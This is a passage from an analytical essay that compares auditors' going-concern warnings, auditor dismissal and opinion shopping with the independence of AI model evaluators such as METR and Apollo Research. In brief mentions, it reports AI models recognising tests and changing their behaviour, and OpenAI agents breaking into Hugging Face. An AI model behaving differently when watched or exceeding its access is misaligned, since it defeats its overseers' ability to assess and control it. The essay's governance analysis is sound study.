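Papakostas and colleagues point out that an auditor who cares only about being right should warn more often if warnings cause bankruptcies. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of failure without a warning and a 30% chance with one. The warning then has a 70% chance of being a false alarm, rather than 90%, because the warning itself makes failure more likely. An auditor who cares about the company will keep quiet instead.

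If auditors do avoid warning the companies that a warning would hurt most, the companies they warn are the ones best able to withstand it. Studies of warned companies would then underestimate the harm from a stricter policy. Papakostas and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure only the effect of the warnings that auditors gave.

Citron and Taffler explain less charitably why the belief has lasted in Britain despite the lack of evidence. An auditor under pressure from management can tell himself that silence protects the company's employees and lenders, although it also protects his fee. British ethical guidelines reject this reasoning and require auditors to report truthfully whatever the consequences. That rule suits an auditor who only describes a company's condition. It is harder to apply to an AI evaluator who recommends whether to deploy a model, because a recommendation has to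 take its consequences into account. The evaluator could first state how dangerous the model is and then, separately, whether the danger is serious enough to justify delaying deployment.

### When a warning prevents the harm

A lender's reaction to a going-concern warning can cause bankruptcy because bankruptcy is a failure to pay debts. The commercial reaction to an adverse deployment opinion does not cause the harm that the opinion predicts. If a hospital cancels its contract after reading the opinion, the developer loses money, but the model does not become more likely to help someone attack a power grid.

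An adverse opinion could still cause harm in other ways. Attackers could learn how to bypass a filter from a published report, which is a reason to give such details to the developer privately. A developer that loses revenue might also lay off the staff who watch for misuse. Apart from such cases, inducement should be a smaller problem for AI evaluators than for auditors.

A warning is much more likely to prevent the failure it predicts than to cause it. After Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed the training and released a different version, so nobody will find out what the early version would have done in public use.

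Acting on an evaluator's warnings can make a good evaluator look useless. Suppose an evaluator examines 100 models and objects to 20, of which 10 would have caused serious harm. It approves the other 80, two of which cause harm. Half of its objections were right, and it found 10 of the 12 dangerous models. But if developers repair or withhold all 20 models it objected to, none of those models causes harm. Every objection then looks like a false alarm, and the approved models look more dangerous than the rejected ones.

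Now suppose developers overrule the evaluator on five of the 20, chosen at random. On average, two or three of those five would cause harm, compared with two of the 80 approved models, so the evaluator's skill would be visible. In practice, developers would probably overrule objections where they trusted their own safeguards, which would make the evaluator look worse than it was. A reckless developer might instead release the most dangerous models because they were also the most capable.

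Commercial damage to the developer cannot replace this missing evidence. Suppose a start-up withdraws its only model after an adverse opinion, loses its main customer and closes. An auditor who had doubted the company's survival could count the closure as a correct warning, but the AI evaluator could not, because the closure is not evidence of how dangerous the model was. If the model was safe, the loss is part of the harm done by a false alarm.

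Researchers could still test parts of an adverse opinion. The developer could keep the rejected checkpoint and let a second evaluator examine it in isolation, without knowing what the first had concluded. If the two evaluators used different methods and found the same dangerous behaviour, the first finding would be less likely to be a quirk of the first evaluator's tests. Testing the repaired version in the same way would show whether the repair had worked, unless the model detected the tests and changed its behaviour.

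A limited release could provide evidence from real use. If an evaluator predicts that users will bypass a model's filter against medical fraud, the developer could offer the model to a few hundred monitored customers and count how often they bypass it. The developer could also give a randomly chosen half of them a stronger filter, an experiment that auditors cannot run. A limited release is acceptable only where the developer can catch and reverse the harm, so it would be unacceptable for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

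Evaluators could also learn from similar models that other developers released with the same weakness. As with comparisons between warned and unwarned companies, the other model may differ in ways that outsiders cannot see. The comparison is more informative if the evaluator's opinion specified the harm and when it would occur. Otherwise, the evaluator could too easily find some harmful model and call it confirmation.

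## What do evaluators lose by giving bad news?

An auditor who gives a going-concern opinion becomes more likely to lose the client. This is the best-supported finding about what auditors risk by giving bad news, and researchers have replicated it in many countries. It is much less clear that auditors soften their opinions to keep clients, because they also want to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Even an AI evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, and the developer can withhold that permission next time.

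### Dismissal after a warning

*Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching* (Chow and Rice, 1982) found that American companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion, which was then the usual way to express doubt about a company's survival. *Costs Associated With Going-Concern-Modified Audit Opinions* (Carey, Geiger and O'Connell, 2008) found a similar pattern after going-concern opinions in Australia.

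Some of these changes are not punishment for the warning. A cinema chain that is running out of money may replace a Big Four firm with a cheaper local one, or a new owner may prefer the auditor it already uses for its other businesses. The auditor may also resign to avoid a lawsuit if the chain collapses. A simple comparison of warned and unwarned companies counts all of these as switches after a warning.

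Belgium offers a better test because companies there must engage their audit firm for three years at a time. A company that resents a warning in the first year has to wait two years to change auditors, but after a third-year warning it can do so almost at once. *Going-concern opinions, auditor switching, and the self-fulfilling prophecy effect* shows that clients warned in the last year of the term were four times as likely to change auditors when it ended as clients warned in the first two years. Both groups had received warnings, so financial trouble alone can't easily explain the gap.

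Resentment is a plausible explanation, but a company warned in the first year has also had two years to recover, or to get used to its auditor's caution. The result is about what clients do, so it does not show that auditors hold back warnings in the third year, although they have an obvious reason to.

American companies dismissed fewer auditors over going-concern opinions after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act moved the power to hire and dismiss the auditor from managers, whom such an opinion embarrasses, to a committee of the board. But the scandals that led to the act had also made any sudden change of auditor look suspicious, and companies may have kept their auditors partly for that reason.

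### Fees and other services

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor Independence, 'Low Balling', and Disclosure Regulation*, explains why losing a client costs an auditor more than one year's fee. An auditor spends much of the first year learning how a new client works, and often charges less than this costs to win the business. It earns the money back in later years, when it can work faster and a rival would still have to learn how the client works. If the client leaves early, the auditor loses those later profits. The client's threat to leave is also more believable if a rival with the same expertise has an office nearby.

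Many audit firms also sell their clients tax advice, consulting and other services. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. An auditor that reports doubts about such a client's survival risks losing both fees.

In 2001, American companies had to start publishing what they paid their auditors, which let researchers check whether auditors who earned more from a client were less willing to warn that it might fail. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied these warnings, called going-concern opinions, at financially distressed companies in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* They found no link between the opinions and non-audit fees, audit fees or the total. They suggest that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed what auditors could have gained by keeping quiet.

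Under that explanation, a study can find no effect even though fees tempt auditors to keep quiet. Suppose a distressed client has a 17% chance of going bankrupt within the year (the other numbers in this example are invented). The auditor expects $500,000 of future profit from the client if it survives, and a warning would raise the chance of dismissal from 10% to 25%. The expected cost of warning is 83% × 15% × $500,000, or about $62,000. If the auditor keeps quiet and the client goes bankrupt, there is a 5% chance of a lawsuit that costs $10 million. The expected cost of silence is 17% × 5% × $10 million, or $85,000, so the auditor warns.

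For a client twice as large, with twice the profit at stake and lawsuits twice as expensive, both costs double and the auditor still warns. A researcher who compared the two clients would find no effect of fees, although each fee gave the auditor a reason to stay silent. If a new law halved the cost of lawsuits, silence would cost about $42,000 for the smaller client and $85,000 for the larger one. The auditor would then warn neither client, and the researcher would again find no difference.

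Studies of other periods and countries do find an effect of fees, though not always in the same direction:

| Study | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Sidhu (2001), *Professionalism vs Commercialism* | Bankrupt Australian companies | Fewer warnings where non-audit work made up more of the fees |
| Li (2009), *Does Client Importance Affect Auditor Independence at the Office Level?* | United States, 2001 | No link between a client's importance to the local office and warnings |
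| The same study | United States, 2003 | More warnings to important clients |
| Blay and Geiger (2013), *Auditor Fees and Auditor Independence* | Distressed American companies, 2004 to 2006 | Fewer warnings to clients that paid more for non-audit services |
| Ettredge, Fuerherm and colleagues (2017), *Client Pressure and Auditor Independence* | United States, financial crisis | Signs of fewer warnings in 2008 to clients on which the local office depended |

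Two of these studies look at the local office because a client that hardly matters to a national firm can matter a great deal to the partners who sign its audit. A client paying $2 million provides a negligible share of revenue at a firm that earns billions, but a quarter of the revenue at an office that earns $8 million.

The American results conflict, perhaps partly because the studies used different samples and measures. Changes in auditors' fear of lawsuits and regulators could also explain the conflict. In 2003, shortly after Enron and the collapse of Arthur Andersen, auditors had most to fear from missing the failure of a large client. By the middle of the decade that fear had probably weakened, and fees had more influence. This explanation fits the evidence that the extra caution after Enron did not last, but it is a guess, because none of these studies measured how afraid the auditors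 were.

Auditors are probably most tempted to withhold a warning when a client is in trouble but likely to survive, because it would then keep paying them. The client's survival would also make the warning a false alarm, which gives the auditor a respectable reason to leave it out.

### People who know each other

Accountants often leave an audit firm to work for one of its clients, so the client's finance director may be a former colleague of the partner who checks the accounts. Lennox (2005), in *Audit Quality and Executive Officers' Affiliations with CPA Firms*, found that American companies with such executives were more likely to receive clean opinions.

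This could be a sign of capture, since it's harder to tell a former colleague that the company may not survive, and the former colleague knows how the audit firm plans its tests. But a finance director who has spent ten years as an auditor may also prepare better accounts, which would deserve more clean opinions.

### Access instead of fees

If a developer stops working with an evaluator, the evaluator can still test the public version of the model after release, but it loses the chance to test the model earlier, when an objection could stop the release. The evaluator may also lose access to internal models, a model's unedited reasoning, and the employees who know how the developer trained it.

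An evaluator that relies on a few developers for such access is in much the same position as an audit office with one big client. METR's *Updates*, a list of its shorter publications, has 14 entries for 2026 up to 5 November. Eight are reviews or tests of a particular developer's models or systems, six at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. The list omits some of METR's larger reports, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that METR would lose much of this work if Anthropic alone withdrew.

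METR writes that it gave the four developers in its 2026 exercise the option to withdraw silently because it needs good relationships with companies. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting when a company wanted something removed from the report. Companies had some interesting supporting details removed, and METR did not always tell readers, because it judged that those details did not change its conclusions.

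METR describes the unflattering claims it left out as neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. A careful evaluator with nothing to fear might leave such claims out too. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back will find it easier to decide that an awkward claim is irrelevant, and may not notice that it is doing so. Readers can tell from METR's disclosure which way any bias would run, but not how large it was, because they can't see the omitted claims.

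A reader commenting on the report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was probably true in early 2026, when a developer could decline an outside review with little consequence, but it was less true by the summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and a glowing report from an obviously friendly evaluator would not have helped the company much.

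METR's terms have also improved. A nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its review of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations in that review, and OpenAI had helped limit the subjects they could cover. The companies in the 2026 exercise had no right to approve the public report.

So far, evaluators that have criticised Anthropic or OpenAI have mostly been able to work with them again. Anthropic went back to Apollo Research after Apollo's adverse advice on Claude Opus 4. In March 2026, METR reported several new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR later reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports in May, October and November, and tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September.

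This is encouraging, but these developers are the ones most willing to invite outsiders in. No published case involves an evaluator telling one of them not to release a finished model.

Contracts for a single model increase the threat of losing the client. In Belgium, an auditor in the first year of a term can give bad news knowing that the client must keep it for two more years. An AI evaluator hired for one model at a time is always in the position of an auditor in the last year of a term, because the developer can choose another evaluator for the next model.

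### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded mainly by donations. According to METR, its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding programme based at the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the European Union's regulator for general-purpose models. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones or from anyone giving at those employees' direction.

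This rule is stricter than an earlier one. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding. Half would have been a very high limit, because an evaluator that gets 40% of its income from a developer's staff has much the same problem as one that gets it from the developer, especially if the staff own shares in the company.

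METR does accept a large quantity of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for the use of their models. These are the closest thing it has to a fee, and it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives. A developer could withdraw the tokens without breaking any promise about access for evaluations, and METR would then have to buy them or do less research.

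METR has more pressing problems than money. In August 2026, it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, so it could lose one developer's goodwill and still pay its staff, whereas an audit office that loses its largest client may have to lay people off.

Many donors fund AI safety work because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and an evaluator that depends on them may worry more about missing a hazard than about raising a false alarm. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single gift of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also helped start Apollo Research in 2023. If one donor supports several evaluators, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks, even if the donor never interferes.

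Evaluators that receive donations can also take money from developers. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, used OpenAI's money to build a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. Its contract prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and reported an impressive score on those problems. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that OpenAI was paying. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, later said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. The score may have been sound, but readers had to judge it without knowing who had paid for the test.

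### Staff and the companies they might join

Barnes called hiring the main constraint on METR's work. Developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, so METR needs people who follow the latest research closely, and those people could earn far more at a developer. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* also says that METR's future as an auditor depends on whether it can hire enough skilled people without taking them away from its research, and on whether companies will give it access.

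A shortage of staff can weaken an opinion without anyone intending it. If an evaluator has only three people who can judge training methods, and two developers plan releases in the same week, it has to review at least one of them less thoroughly, which makes it less likely to find a reason to object.

High salaries at developers also mean that an evaluator's employee may be assessing a future employer. Auditors have the same problem, and the result on executives who are former auditors gives some reason to worry. In AI, developers' staff also leave to become evaluators. They know where a developer's weaknesses are likely to be and may be harder to fool, but they may also still own shares in the company or have friends there.

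In September 2026, these ties became a political issue. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics had also singled out individuals, including some at METR, for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible threat to human survival.

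One complaint is that evaluators close to the companies might be too lenient, and the other is that evaluators from a movement that fears AI might be too ready to object. Both could be true of different people in the same organisation, but it would be odd to assume that the two biases cancel out.

Curi also notes that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. This answers the charge that the investigator was examining a company whose parent body a spouse helped to govern, but it leaves open when Christiano and OpenAI began to discuss the appointment. An investigator may go easier on a spouse's prospective board, not only a current one. American auditor independence rules bar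 people from working on the audit of a company while their spouse sits on its board.

AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. Excluding everyone with a friend or former colleague at a developer would leave few people able to do the work. This justifies tolerating some ties, but not letting someone with a close tie lead the investigation. METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses the remaining ones in its reports.

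### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees inside the developer, who can lose their jobs. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

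OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers over confidentiality. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broke the trust on which the company's work depends. The company later added that the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

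The researchers replied with a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

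Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not said what information it means or which rule each researcher broke. Both accounts of Korbak's case could be accurate, since he may have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something he was not allowed to share. Developers need to protect secrets, and they would give evaluators less access if staff could decide for themselves what to hand over.

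But the uncertainty also does harm. Suppose an evaluator asks an engineer whether anyone has seen the monitoring system miss something serious. If the engineer knows that a colleague lost his job over his dealings with an evaluator, but not exactly what he did wrong, the engineer will probably refer the question to a lawyer or answer vaguely. The researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the case had already made people less willing to disagree openly about safety.

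An evaluator has little protection against this. METR can publish its dealings with a developer and decline work on bad terms, but it cannot know what an employee decided not to mention. Its earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report relied partly on an interview with an employee, and such interviews are much less useful if the employee is afraid. OpenAI could limit the damage by stating which kinds of disclosure to evaluators it allows, without revealing anything about the three people it dismissed.

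### Evaluators with other business from the developer

Officials who distrust the nonprofits could turn to commercial firms. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complains that many existing evaluations measure only performance and not, for instance, how often a model writes software with security holes. A large contractor can hire more people than a nonprofit, and fewer of them are likely to have worked for an AI developer.

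It is also more likely to have other business with the developer. Accenture, a consulting company that does evaluation work for Anthropic, is an example. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude, so they could help Accenture's customers adopt it. If an Accenture evaluator advised against deploying the next Claude model, the advice could hold up a product that thousands of colleagues were preparing to sell.

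A consulting company that evaluates a developer's model and also builds its services around it has a conflict of interest closer to the problem of non-audit services than anything METR faces. The conflict is worse in one respect. An auditor that also sells tax advice to a client earns money from that client, while the consulting company also earns money from customers who use the model, so it would suffer along with the developer if they lost confidence in the model.

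The usual safeguard is to keep the evaluators in a separate team whose pay does not depend on sales. This protects them from direct pressure, provided that sales managers cannot choose, promote or dismiss them. It does less to reduce the company's own interest in avoiding adverse opinions, because the same senior managers run both sides and know what an adverse opinion would cost. Disclosing the relationship helps readers only if they also learn its size. A firm that earns $1 million from evaluating a developer's models and $2 million from its other work with that developer has far less revenue at risk than one that earns $1 million and $500 million, but both could truthfully publish the same statement that they have a commercial relationship.

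## Can clients shop for a better opinion?

Some clients probably can shop for a better opinion. Companies in several countries seem to change auditors more often when a new auditor is less likely than the current one to warn that they may not survive. It is uncertain how often they switch for that reason, because nobody sees the opinion that the auditor they didn't choose would have given. Bond issuers can shop more easily, by collecting preliminary ratings from several agencies and publishing the best. An AI developer has even more options, such as choosing which version of a model the evaluator tests, but no published case shows a developer using them to get a better opinion.

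### Why early studies found no shopping

Researchers first looked for opinion shopping by comparing a company's last opinion from its old auditor with its first opinion from the new one. American studies, including Chow and Rice (1982) and Krishnan (1994), found that opinions did not generally improve after a company switched auditors.

More recent raw data look much the same. In *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014) counted 2,524 auditor changes among American companies between 2004 and 2012. Among companies that had received a warning the year before, 82% of those that changed auditor received another, compared with 84% of those that stayed. Among companies that had received a clean opinion the year before, 11% of those that changed auditor received a warning, compared with 5% of those that stayed.

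But these comparisons can miss successful shopping. Suppose a toy maker with a clean opinion loses its largest customer. Its current auditor now has a 90% chance of giving a warning, while a new auditor has a 70% chance, so the toy maker changes auditors. If 100 companies in this position do the same, about 70 receive a warning. A researcher who compares their opinions before and after the change sees 70 new warnings and concludes that changing auditors did not help, although about 20 more companies would have received a warning if they had all stayed. Comparing them with companies that kept their auditors does not help much, because most of those companies have not lost their largest customer.

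### Predicting the opinion nobody gave

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, compared the audit opinion each company could expect after keeping or replacing its auditor with the one it could have expected from the opposite choice. He first built a statistical model of audit opinions that covered companies that changed auditor and companies that did not. The model predicts this year's opinion from last year's opinion and the company's finances, and these factors can have different weights for new and existing auditors. For every company, it estimates P₀, the probability of an unfavourable opinion if the company keeps its auditor, and P₁, the probability if it hires a new one. For the toy maker, P₀ is 90% and P₁ is 70%.

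The difference between them then goes into another model, which predicts whether a company will change auditor:

score for changing = θ₀ + θ₁ × (P₀ − P₁) + θ₂ × other characteristics

A higher score means a higher probability of a change of auditor. If θ₁ is positive, companies are more likely to change auditor when doing so would reduce their risk of an unfavourable opinion. Lennox found this pattern among British companies between 1988 and 1994. By the model's estimate, these companies would have received more unfavourable opinions if they had made the opposite decisions about changing auditor.

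Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to American data from 1996 to 1998, covering 828 auditor dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor. He excluded auditor resignations because the company did not choose those changes. He estimated θ₁ at 1.77, more than six times its standard error, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

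In 142 of the 828 dismissals (17.1%), P₀ was higher than P₁, and Lennox attributed these to shopping. These dismissals reduced the companies' predicted risk of an unfavourable opinion by an average of 18 percentage points, while the other 686 increased it by an average of 1.7 points. Across all 828, the average reduction was less than two points, which helps explain why studies that combined all the changes found so little improvement.

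Other evidence suggests that the model does identify opinion shopping. The dismissals it attributed to shopping came an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the others. A company that wants to avoid a warning has reason to wait until it can tell what its auditor will write, and a late change also gives the new auditor less time to find problems. Audit committees, the board members who oversee the audit, approved 38% of the shopping dismissals and 65% of the others. Lennox found that this gap reflected disapproval, not just committees taking no part in the decision. Independent members were also more likely to leave a committee that had disapproved of a shopping dismissal.

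All this happened under fairly strict disclosure rules. American public companies had to report a change of auditor promptly, along with any disagreement or unfavourable opinion in the previous two years. British companies had no similar requirement to notify their stock exchange.

### What the method assumes

Lennox's method depends on public data capturing the differences between companies that change auditor and those that do not. Suppose a new owner promises to pay the toy maker's debts and brings in its own auditor. The promise gives the new auditor a good reason to issue a clean opinion, but if the promise is missing from the data, the clean opinion counts in the model as evidence that new auditors are lenient.

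Lennox checked for other motives by leaving out the 163 American companies that had explained why they dismissed their auditors, most often citing a wish for lower fees. The result barely changed (θ₁ fell to 1.67). This is only mildly reassuring, since some of the other 665 companies presumably had the same motive and did not state it.

The model also treats new auditors as much more alike than they are. A real company would approach particular firms, some strict and some lenient. *Opinion Shopping and Auditor Demand* (Zhu, 2025) proposes a version of the method that allows for differences in how audit firms work.

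The number of shoppers is less reliable than the estimate of θ₁. A company that changes auditor to save money counts as a shopper if the new auditor is also less likely to warn it. Choi and colleagues classified 1,004 of 2,524 auditor changes (40%) as shopping, but their method cannot show that the managers in all 1,004 cases were seeking a better opinion.

The published version of their research uses an even broader definition of shopping, which includes companies that stayed with their auditor when staying gave them the better chance of a clean opinion. By that definition, an estimated 57% of about 3,560 distressed American companies shopped, according to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019). But a similar figure could arise by chance. Suppose 10% of companies change auditor each year, and a change would reduce the risk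 of a warning for 40% of all companies. If no company considered the opinion when deciding whether to change, 4% would change and benefit and 54% would stay and benefit, so the method would count 58% as shoppers.

The results for companies that failed are more worrying. Among 142 that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion, compared with 19% of the others. Some of this gap may exist because the shoppers' finances looked better, but it is also consistent with shopping hiding real trouble from investors. Shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006, soon after the PCAOB began overseeing auditors, and then returned to its earlier level, much as auditors' extra caution faded after Enron.

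### A different view or a weaker auditor?

A company may leave an auditor it considers too pessimistic and find another who honestly disagrees, or it may look for one who will give in to pressure. Either way it gets a better opinion, so Choi and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by what happened after the switch. If the new auditors only held a different view of the company's prospects, there would be little reason to expect worse accounts or higher fees.

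The researchers found that companies that changed auditor to shop for a better opinion reported profits that depended more on unusual accounting estimates, and more often had to correct their accounts later. These companies also paid their new auditors about 6% more than other companies that changed auditor paid theirs. In the later, published study, companies that shopped but kept their auditor were no more likely to correct their accounts than companies that had not shopped. The researchers suggest that a new auditor is easier to pressure because it has not yet earned back the cost of getting to know the client.

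This points towards weaker auditors, although the higher fees could have more than one explanation. Choi and colleagues reject more thorough work as one, because the accounts got worse. But an auditor may also charge a risky client more to cover a possible lawsuit, without doing extra work or agreeing to be lenient.

A new auditor can also miss a problem because it knows less about the company. Lennox found that changes of auditor made British audit reports less accurate for this reason (*Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, 1998). He still concluded that managers who change auditors to avoid a warning do not necessarily act against investors' interests.

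### Changing the partner instead of the firm

A company can also shop without leaving its audit firm, by getting the firm to put a different partner in charge of the audit. Outsiders can study this in China because audit reports there name the partners. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) applied Lennox's method to changes of partner and found that companies did shop successfully. When a company's opinion improved after a change, the new partner tended to have a record of giving more clean opinions than the old one. These companies also reported lower-quality earnings.

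Clients were more likely to succeed in shopping for a partner if they were economically important to the audit firm, and less likely if the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation, perhaps because its partners have more of their own money at risk and so watch each other more closely.

Chinese companies seem to shop in the same way for opinions on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. *Partner-Level internal control opinion shopping and its economic consequences* (2023) links successful shopping to weaker earnings quality and to more "tunneling", in which controlling shareholders divert company money to themselves. The shoppers were slow to fix their controls and more likely to face sanctions from regulators. Investors apparently did not notice, since share prices reacted the same way to the shoppers' earnings announcements as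 to other companies' announcements.

Other researchers have not found that companies shop by changing partners. In Spain, *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies shopped by changing audit firms, but found no evidence that they did so by changing partners. Differences between the Spanish and Chinese audit markets could explain that result, but not the result of a Taiwanese master's thesis that also used Chinese data. *The Preference of Partner- or Firm-level Opinion-Shopping* (Xiao, 2017) studied companies listed in China from 1999 to 2012, with 12,765 company-years for changes of partner and 16,525 for changes of firm. It found that shopping by changing firms was widespread but shopping by changing partners was not. Companies that tried a new partner without success tended to change firms next.

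The evidence that companies can shop for a different audit firm is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can shop for a different partner. Partner shopping still matters for AI, because a developer might keep a respected evaluator but ask for a more sympathetic team leader, and the evaluator's name on the report would not reveal the change.

### Picking the best of several ratings

A public company normally has one auditor at a time, and has to dismiss it before another can sign its audit opinion. By contrast, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank issuing complex bonds, such as those backed by a bundle of mortgages, could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary view, pay for the rating it liked best and leave the others unpublished.

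Choosing the highest rating biases published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond's true quality is 60 out of 100. Each agency's estimate is correct on average, but estimates vary around 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The issuer receives estimates of 52, 59 and 70, and publishes the 70. Over many such bonds, the published rating will average 68.5, because the highest of three independent draws from a normal curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If investors consider any bond rated above 70 safe, they would wrongly consider such a bond safe 16% of the time with a single rating, and 40% of the time with the best of three.

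| Standard deviation of each estimate | One rating | Best of two | Best of three | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 60 | 61.1 | 61.7 | 62.3 |
| 10 points | 60 | 65.6 | 68.5 | 71.6 |

The economists Skreta and Veldkamp used a model of this kind to explain why ratings became inflated only in the years before the crisis, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. In the model, each agency gives an unbiased estimate of an asset's value. The issuer can look at several estimates and disclose only the most favourable. Investors then buy the asset, taking the published rating at face value. The estimates differ much more for complex assets than for simple ones.

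Whether an issuer shops for a rating depends on how far apart the agencies' estimates are. If a second rating costs the equivalent of three points, the issuer won't buy one for the simple bond in the table, where it adds 1.1 points on average, but will for the complex bond, where it adds 5.6. Published ratings could therefore rise as bonds became more complex, even if no agency lowered its standards. More competition between agencies makes the problem worse in this model, because it gives the issuer more estimates to choose from.

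Investors could correct for the bias if they knew how many ratings the issuer had seen, for instance by subtracting 8.5 points from the best of three. But if they see only the published rating, they have to apply the same discount to an issuer that asked only one agency, which gives that issuer a reason to shop too.

Evidence from credit ratings suggests that shopping was only part of the problem. In *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later. This is consistent with shopping, since other agencies may have given harsher opinions that the issuer did not publish. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, found nearly the opposite among the top-rated slices of collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of other debts. Slices rated by both Moody's and Standard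 & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. The paper also found that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. If that is right, the agencies' estimates were not all honest, and the threat of shopping may have made them more lenient before any issuer had gone elsewhere.

### How an AI developer could shop

An AI developer is more like a bond issuer than an audit client. It can employ several evaluators at once, and it does not have to dismiss one publicly before hiring another. It can also predict their opinions better than most audit clients can, because it can run similar tests on its own model first.

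The most obvious way to shop for an opinion is to hire several evaluators and publish one favourable result. In the earlier invented example, an evaluator detects 60% of hazardous models, so a hazardous model has a 40% chance of getting a clean opinion from one evaluator. If the developer hires three evaluators whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one clean opinion rises to 78%.

| What the developer does | Chance that the model is hazardous |
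|---|---|
| Has no outside test | 2.0% |
| Hires one evaluator, which gives a clean opinion | 1.0% |
| Hires three and publishes one clean opinion | 1.6% |
| Hires three and publishes three clean opinions | 0.2% |

A reader who sees a single clean opinion cannot tell whether the risk is 1.0% or 1.6%. In the second case the opinion gives the reader very little information, although the evaluator that signed it did nothing wrong. Three evaluators are much better than one if the developer publishes all their conclusions, but the benefit shrinks if the evaluators share a weakness.

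Evaluators differ in how they respond to a model that can recognise tests. With Claude Opus 4.6, the British institute found no sabotage, while Apollo refused to give an assessment. A developer that wanted only reassurance would have preferred the institute's response, but the public learned about both.

Choosing between evaluators is only one of the routes open to a developer:

| What the developer controls | How it could get a better opinion | What is on record |
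|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | Hire the one with the weakest tests or the most lenient standard | Developers choose most of their outside testers; no known case of choosing one for leniency |
| The checkpoint | Submit a safer version than the one it releases, or avoid a retest | Apollo (Claude Opus 4) and the British institute (GPT-5.5) did not verify the final version |
| The question | Leave out the risk most likely to produce an objection | OpenAI helped limit the subjects of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss-120b |
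| The time allowed | Leave too little time to find the problem | METR had a relatively short time with o3; Apollo stopped its work on Opus 4.6 because better tests would have taken much longer |
| Publication | Release favourable opinions and hold back the rest | OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5; companies in METR's 2026 exercise could withdraw without the public knowing |

The last column shows that developers have had these opportunities, but not that they used them to shop for a better opinion. Deadlines and technical faults can limit an evaluation as much as a plan to avoid bad news can. Giving Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 did not help Anthropic, though the lack of a retest could have.

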